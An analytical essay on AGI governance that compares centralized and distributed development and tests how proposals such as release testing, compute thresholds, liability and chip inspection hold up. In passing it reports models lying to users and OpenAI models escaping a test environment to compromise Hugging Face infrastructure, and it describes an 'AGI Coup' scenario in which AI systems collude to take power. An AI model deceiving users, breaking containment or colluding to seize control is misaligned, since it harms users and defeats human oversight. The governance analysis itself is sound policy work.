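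Hadshar and Davidson preferred several well-regulated projects to a single one, but the United States still has no regulation of this kind. So far, the alternative to a single project is several lightly regulated ones, which weakens their case.

One author has moved a little toward favoring fewer projects. In 2025 a reader pointed out that several companies had released models that lied to users, and that people, including the reader, kept using them because they were so capable. The author agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumers to reward safety, and said they had become more worried about racing. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but that two were probably better than six.

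### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on who owns the developers and takes no position on whether there should be one or several. He proposes that one or more private companies build AGI, with shares that people and governments worldwide can buy. The companies would follow government safety rules. In return, the host government would promise not to nationalize them, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

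Bostrom prefers a company with international shareholders to nationalization mainly because property law already exists and people broadly trust it, whereas a government would have to invent new rules for a national project. Investors would also have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. A rival country that owned shares might be less desperate to win the race or to sabotage the leader, though Bostrom doesn't expect this to make China give up its own projects. Private investors would fund the company, and governments could adopt the model without waiting for a treaty.

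He also considers share ownership fairer than a US state project, which would exclude everyone but Americans, about 4.2% of the world's population, from ownership. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. A national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

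The comparison is less convincing for influence than for profit. In his example, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Class C shares might go to founders and other key parties. If 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have

(1 × 1,000) ÷ (1 × 1,000 + 99 × 1) ≈ 91% of the votes

Bostrom offers these figures only as an illustration and wants voting rights spread widely. But Anthropic followed a similar pattern when it went public. New investors could share in the profits, while the founders kept a majority of the ordinary votes.

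The model relies on the host government respecting property rights even when a company becomes immensely valuable or important to national security. Bostrom recognises this weakness and suggests reinforcing the promises with treaties, data centres in several countries, and a system that would stop the American data centres if enough foreign governments withheld a regular coded signal. In 2026 the US government left Anthropic's shareholders alone but restricted whom the company could serve, so the assumption held for ownership but much less well for the freedom to do business that makes ownership valuable.

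Bostrom's proposal allows some of that interference, because the host government could block unsafe products. He also expects very fast progress to require unusually close ties between the company and officials. But those ties would make it harder for a foreign investor to tell a safety rule from a seizure. A Japanese pension fund could own part of a company whose best model Japanese customers weren't allowed to use.

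### Making a centralized project less dangerous

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to limit the damage. She takes no position on whether it should. She wants the project to keep checking how hard alignment is, to stay willing to abandon the race, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts:

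1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly to the leadership, with protection for whistleblowers and a formal way to dissent.
2. **Pause protocols.** Staff or leaders can stop work in an emergency, and the project must show that it is safe to continue before each new stage.
3. **Board oversight.** Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs.
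4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors check the project, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It follows other countries' progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt to seize power from inside.
6. **A verification project.** Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement, perhaps through controls built into chips.
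7. **An automated research plan.** The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out AI research.

The reporting rules are the most concrete. Staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple or a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. In 2025 OpenAI's own safety framework required new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 25-fold a year, those thresholds would be reached about every two and a half, five and seven months, respectively. For urgent warnings she points to CRITIC, an American intelligence system that began in 1959. In its first year it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

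Most of these features deal with accidents better than with abuse of power. A board can block a training run only if the president and the project's managers obey it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralized project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power, and a legal veto is only a partial answer. Congress could at least create the board before the project had a model that people would fight to control.

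Many of the features would also work in private companies. A company can have an internal auditor, a dissent channel and a rule for pausing, and a law could require all three. Work on these features is worthwhile because it doesn't depend on guessing correctly who will build AGI.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight possible futures, sorted according to how centralized development is and whom it strengthens. They began with a literature review and a few draft scenarios, then revised the scenarios after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

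| | Strengthens the US | Strengthens its rivals | Weakens both | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** the US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the chips | **Cold War 2:** China draws level and both sides arm | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap, and states lose control of who has it | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers partly evade |
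| One leader | **The New '90s:** the US government controls development and rivals fall more than a year behind | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI suits surveillance and central control, and China benefits most | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems cooperate to take power from people | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears falling behind for good and turns to force |

The scenarios are useful for examining assumptions. The New '90s, for instance, assumes that foreign rivals are more than a year behind and that AI is better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, which leads the government to take direct control. By late 2026 Mythos had made the assumption about software flaws look plausible, but Washington had left the labs in private hands. The assumption about foreign rivals was false, at least for published models. An official who wanted that future would have to explain how the lead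 over those rivals would grow.

The scenarios can't show which future is likely, because Pavel and colleagues deliberately chose extreme outcomes over probable ones. They also warn that the experts' blind spots may have influenced the selection. CFG, the think tank behind the European "CERN for AI" blueprint, also uses concentration of development as one of two variables in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* scenarios, which it describes as plausible paths, not predictions.

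RAND's table cannot show that centralization decides the outcome, although the report calls it a crucial determinant. The team deliberately wrote a scenario for every box, so each kind of outcome appears under both centralized and decentralized development. The claim about centralization comes from the interviews and the assumptions behind each scenario.

RAND's rows also don't match Hadshar and Davidson's question, so a reader can't use the table to decide whether the American labs should merge. One American project racing one Chinese project would belong in the top row, with Cold War 2, even though each country had centralized AI development. Several companies race each other in the AGI Coup, but it is in the bottom row.

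### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the debate turns on facts that are still unknown, such as how China would respond to a merger of American labs and whether the government could secure several labs at once. It also depends heavily on beliefs about timing and advantage. In a series of RAND crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who believed that the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive government response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

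The most important factual dispute is probably how likely misalignment is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so by their estimate merging the labs could reduce that risk by less than ten percentage points. Someone who put the chance at 50% would see much more to gain from a merger.

People could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Suppose merging the labs cut the risk of an AI takeover by three percentage points and raised the risk of a permanent human dictatorship by four. With these invented numbers, merging is the better choice only if a takeover is more than 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, times as bad as the dictatorship. Many people would say it is, because a takeover might kill everyone. One of the authors replied on LessWrong that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

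RAND and Bostrom also differ on whose interests to count. RAND sorts its futures by their effect on American power, which suits a report for American policymakers. Bostrom counts people in every country. A safe American project that won the race and kept most of the benefits at home would be one of the best outcomes in RAND's table, but Bostrom would object that it left out more than 95% of humanity.

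## Which governance proposals fail if the form changes?

Most proposals for governing AI assume that a few private companies build the strongest models and run them on their own servers. This described the United States well in late 2026. But many of the proposals would stop working if a government ran the leading project, if anyone could download the best models, or if companies kept their best models in-house.

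### Testing before release

A testing rule lets officials check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, before its release. A licensing rule also lets them refuse the release. The US government's 30-day reviews are officially voluntary, and in June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic asked for firmer rules.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory test for the most capable models, which CAISI would run once it had enough staff and computing capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

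The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that such a test constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to finish it. If five labs each released five major models a year and each test took 30 days, CAISI would have 750 days of testing to do and would need to run about two tests at a time all year. If it could run only one at a time, it would finish 12 of the 25 tests, and developers could release the other 13 models untested.

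Anthropic's proposal is stricter. According to Quartz (2026), it would let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. It would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Both proposals work best when a developer wants to release its model and is subject to American law. A Chinese company can publish weights without asking CAISI. A company that uses a model only in-house would never face a release test, though OpenAI would partly close this gap by having certified private assessors regularly review companies, including their internal use.

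### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law with five elements. Parekh describes them in his newsletter:

1. Developers assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, test the models and can block a training run as well as a release.
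3. Outside evaluators work inside the labs with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. Developers wait before they use a new model to help build the next one.
5. A qualified agency holds back any model that reaches a set level of ability without safeguards to match.

The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could lengthen. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment.

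Even the 60-day wait would be a serious constraint. If new versions of Claude kept arriving about 70 days apart, as Fable 5.2 did, and the rule covered all of them, each would have only about ten days to help with research before its successor was ready. With a 90-day wait, researchers would always be using a model at least one version old. They could still make progress with the older model, so the wait would slow them by much less than 60 or 90 days per version.

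The plan would still work if developers shifted towards using their models internally, because it covers models from the start of training. It would be much less effective for a state project, because the same government would build the model and decide whether to block it. It also does not cover foreign developers, although Amodei wants other countries to adopt the same principles.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh points out that they name no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. The limits therefore depend on every leading company agreeing to them, including those that have signed nothing.

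More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had made a related request in July. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments could build these tools before agreeing on when to use them. The tools would have to work on state projects as well as companies, and any country that could otherwise carry on alone would have to cooperate.

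### The "regulatory capture" objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies that make many small custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports him if the rules apply to everyone. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 40% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million.

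One reply is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Another reply is that a law need not cover small companies. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most start-ups because they fall below its thresholds for revenue and research spending.

These replies are hard to combine. Exempting small developers meets Sacks's objection but leaves out some of the downloadable models that worry the safety advocates, while covering those developers supports much of his argument. The choice depends on how close small developers can get to the frontier. If they stay well behind, an exemption adds little risk. If a start-up can post-train someone else's open model into something dangerous, the exemption becomes the weakest part of the law.

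Other critics distrust Anthropic for the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself when Anthropic is winning. This objection is stronger against voluntary waits than against the law Amodei proposes, since Congress would write the law and an agency would enforce it.

### Compute thresholds and rules for companies

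Regulators can decide which models or companies their rules cover by setting a compute threshold, which triggers checks when a training run uses more than a set number of operations. Belfield defends the threshold as a stand-in for danger, because people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained. It is also easy to apply, since developers can estimate their compute in advance and small projects face no paperwork.

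The threshold is based on the assumption that dangerous models need a great deal of compute. The standard figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Sacks said Anthropic's lower figure of 10<sup>25</sup> is about 100 times below what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of Anthropic's own 2026 models use less than 10 times the 10<sup>25</sup> figure.

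Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less useful. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need 10<sup>25</sup> after

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

Small developers will probably take longer, since they gain less from the new algorithms. Anthropic would review its criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute with measures of ability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That would fix the drift but bring back Belfield's problem. To stop a dangerous training run, an agency would have to test the model at intervals during training.

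Some lawyers and policy researchers would rather regulate the company than the model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers change their models almost weekly. He also notes that many thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning systems, which gained much of their ability in post-training. Rules for a company could cover its security and research practices as well as all its models, including those it uses only in-house. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the compute used to run it, which a rule about the model alone would miss.

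This approach handles internal use better than any release test, but it needs a company to regulate. A volunteer network may have nobody who could hold a licence or pay a fine. A small firm that adapts a published model may be too small to be covered. A government agency that ran its own project could fall outside the law unless Congress wrote it to include agencies.

### Promises, certificates and lawsuits

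The leading companies promise in their own safety frameworks to test their models and add safeguards as the models' abilities grow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that published safety frameworks and risk assessments appear repeatedly in American state laws and in laws abroad, so some of these promises are becoming legal duties. Where they remain voluntary, a company with rivals close behind has a strong reason to weaken them. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's six-week delay involved some sacrifice, though, so voluntary promises have some value.

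A promise binds only the company that made it. A government that took over a lab could drop the lab's framework, and someone who downloads a model never agreed to follow its developer's framework.

Ball wants private bodies to do most of the regulating. The government would authorise several of them to certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and the bodies would compete on cost and methods. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm their users cause. Competition could encourage better methods, but it could also let developers pick the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards against this. Anthropic's June proposal deals with a similar problem by rating and assigning the evaluators.

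The reward is valuable only to a developer that fears being sued by victims of its users' misuse. It would do little for a state project, or for a company that keeps its best model in-house and so has no outside users. Ball acknowledges that a certificate means less for open weights, because the developer can't guarantee the safeguards after release. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

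Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability lawsuits to an approval system. In the EU, strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. This gives developers a reason to prevent harm without an official telling them how, and it doesn't require a list of dangerous abilities.

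Liability works only if the developer can pay. A start-up with $100 million can cover 1% of a $10 billion loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Liability is therefore weakest for some of the small developers that Sacks wants to spare from testing. The government can often avoid liability for its own projects, because American law bars many lawsuits over officials' policy decisions. If a model's weights are open, a victim may have to sue a foreign company over a copy that a stranger modified.

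*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier companies. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research. Each company would have a financial reason to check the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. The scheme needs several companies rich enough to cover each other's losses, so a single national project would have nobody to share the risk with.

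The certifiers disagree with Amodei and OpenAI about what a developer should get in return for compliance. Amodei thinks compliance shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits, and OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors". Without that protection, developers would lose their main reason to join Ball's voluntary system, but a compulsory system could work without it.

### International inspection

National rules can't reach every developer, so some researchers want inspectors to check what other countries are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, such as the size of a training run, without exposing secrets. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is possible to constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify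 and audit.

The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods sets three goals for inspectors: to track where AI chips are, check that they aren't being used for large-scale training, and certify tests of models. The simplest way to track chips is to visit data centres and count the chips there, as inspectors have counted nuclear weapons.

Belfield proposes backing inspections with control of the chip supply, so that countries without an approved system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. He notes that many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He also describes a remote check in which an auditor sends small mathematical puzzles to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a secret training run. The auditor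 learns whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

If a cheat diverts a share f of the chips and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If 1% of a data centre's chips are being used to break the rules, 300 random checks catch at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the data centre has 30,000 chips or a million. Random checks can't find violations on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

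Inspection can fail when the same equipment has both harmless and dangerous uses, as in biology. War on the Rocks points out that a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that a factory owner has legitimate secrets to protect. A data centre with thousands of advanced chips is easier to find than a fermenter, but it also serves ordinary customers. Inspectors would struggle to tell a secret model doing AI research from a hosted service answering questions, because both run inference.

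Inspection could cover a company, a state project or a consortium if the host country agreed. It would be harder if developers trained models across many small sites. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it could erode national sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to know which of a monopoly, inspection or limits on the spread of the technology would be most feasible.

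### Four scenarios from MIRI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, makes the most direct attempt to link governance to who builds AI. It describes four scenarios:

- **Light-Touch.** Private companies build AI with little government interference, much as in 2025.
- **US National Project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and tries to gain control over its development worldwide.
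- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries slow AI down by threatening to damage each other's projects, for instance through cyberattacks on data centres.
- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work, and then use them.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. Lock-in means that bad values or rulers become permanent, as in a stable global dictatorship.

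| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They favour a halt and think every other path carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They expect human extinction if companies build superintelligence soon, which explains much of the rating for loss of control. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate the national project and Light-Touch much lower on that risk, and might prefer either one to a halt, which would delay the benefits of AI, possibly for decades.

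The low ratings for misuse are also questionable. They depend on the national project, or the threat of sabotage, keeping dangerous models from spreading. Chinese open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, so a secure American project wouldn't stop the spread by itself. The scenarios treat open models mainly as a danger of Light-Touch, but foreign developers could also publish weights during an American national project. The scenarios also don't include a consortium that builds AI.

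Barnett and Scher were right that Light-Touch would be hard to sustain. They expected governments to become more involved as AI gained military and economic importance, and the US government was restricting releases within about a year. It has not moved to a national project or a halt, so the United States now falls between their scenarios.

The threat of sabotage works only if projects are secure enough to keep criminals from stealing a model, but not secure enough to stop rival governments from watching and damaging the work. A highly secure state project would undermine the threat, and so would training spread over many small sites. Sabotage is also useless once a developer has published the weights. A consortium might also resist the threat, because an attack on data centres in several countries could start a much wider war.

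A halt would in principle apply to every kind of developer, but it needs the most agreement. Inspectors would have to find the large computer clusters in every major country, and governments would have to act against their own companies. Models that people have already downloaded would keep working, and research on better algorithms needs far fewer chips than training does. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

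The ability to halt AI development in an emergency is easier to defend than a halt itself, because governments that disagree about the danger could still want it. Most of the work on chip tracking and inspection would be the same for either. The July letter makes a similar request, for tools to pace development, but does not ask for a halt.

### One rule under six forms

We can see where the proposals fail by imagining a simple American law under which nobody may release a frontier model until the government has tested it for 30 days.

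A private company with a hosted model would send it to the testers and wait. If they found a serious problem, the company could add filters before launch, and after launch it could still correct anything they had missed. The delay would cost some revenue, since frontier models lose market share quickly. But the company's American competitors would face the same delay, so their relative positions would mostly stay the same.

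A rule that requires testers to approve a model before its public release could fail if a state project builds the model. The project might never release it to the public, and the armed forces could use it from the first day without triggering the rule. If officials did plan a public release, the testers and the developers would both answer to the president, who could order the testers to approve the model. The rule would need a trigger other than release, and a board that the president couldn't easily overrule.

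A consortium would first have to settle whose government does the testing. If nine member countries each insisted on their own 30-day test, one after another, the model would wait 270 days. A joint test would take 30 days, but each member would have to trust the others' experts. The rule could work well for a consortium, because its members would already have a body that decides on releases and a reason to watch each other.

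An open-weight release makes the 30-day test more valuable and harder to enforce. For a model like Amazon's Ergo, the test would be the last chance to stop a mistake. Testers would have to test the model without its safeguards, on the assumption that users will remove them. Moonshot, in China, could ignore the rule. Delaying every closed American model by 30 days would also have cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the best public models in early December from 93 days to 63, without slowing Moonshot.

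The rule would miss internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This harm came before any release. Starting the 30 days before first internal use would cover later work with the model, but testing can itself be dangerous, as it was here.

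A user-run agent may not involve a new model. Someone could download a model that passed a government test a year ago, connect it to new software, and give it a bank password and a list of targets. The test would not have included those tools, and neither the developer nor the government would know the agent existed. Banks and websites could still limit what the agent did, and the police could pursue its owner.

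Changing the trigger from release to first use would fix the rule for internal models, and for a state project if the law bound government agencies. It would not help with foreign weights or user-run agents. Developers would also lose 30 days of use of every new model, and testers would have to examine far more models, including many that no customer would ever use.

### What holds up under most forms

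The table rates the proposals and three supporting measures on whether they would work if governments adopted them. The ratings are rough judgements and ignore how hard each one would be to get adopted, which is partly why an agreed halt scores well.

| Measure | Hosted by a company | State project | Consortium | Open-weight release | Internal use | User-run agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or a licence before release | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
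| Compute thresholds | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rules for companies | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Certified private regulators | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Liability | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Evaluators inside the developer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
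| International inspection | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Threat of sabotage | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Internationally agreed halt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Protecting unreleased weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Better defences against attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

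Incident reporting is probably the least burdensome measure that works under most forms. Anthropic's June proposal would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks companies to report safety incidents "involving deployed models", wording that might not have covered its own accident in July. OpenAI reported the accident to European regulators and the public anyway. The drawbacks of reporting are embarrassment, some lost secrets, and the risk that a report teaches attackers something. A state project could also classify its reports, so some members of Congress would need the right to see them.

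Putting evaluators inside the developer works if the developer is a company or a consortium, whether or not it releases its models. In a state project it works only if the evaluators answer to someone outside the project. Each evaluator is one more person who could leak secrets, and the government would have to compete with the labs for people who understand the work.

Tracking chips helps with any project that needs a large data centre, whoever owns it. It would support compute thresholds, inspection and an off switch, so governments could start tracking before choosing among them. Chip owners would lose some privacy, and tracking would become less useful as algorithms improved. China would also have to cooperate, or at least continue to need foreign chips.

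Protecting unreleased weights helps everyone except open-weight developers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs from stealing its weights. Reaching the higher levels would be expensive and would slow researchers down. Very good security would also weaken deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, so a government can't fully pursue both.

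Better defences are the only measure in the table that works against downloaded weights and user-run agents, because they don't depend on controlling the model. Governments can pay for faster software repairs, disease monitoring and vaccines without knowing who will build the next dangerous model. The cost is mostly public money, which governments would have to keep spending for as long as attackers' tools improved. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, especially in biology, where making a weapon looks much easier than protecting a population from it. Defence is more promising in software, because a supplier can repair a flaw for millions of users at once, provided they install the update before an attacker uses the flaw.
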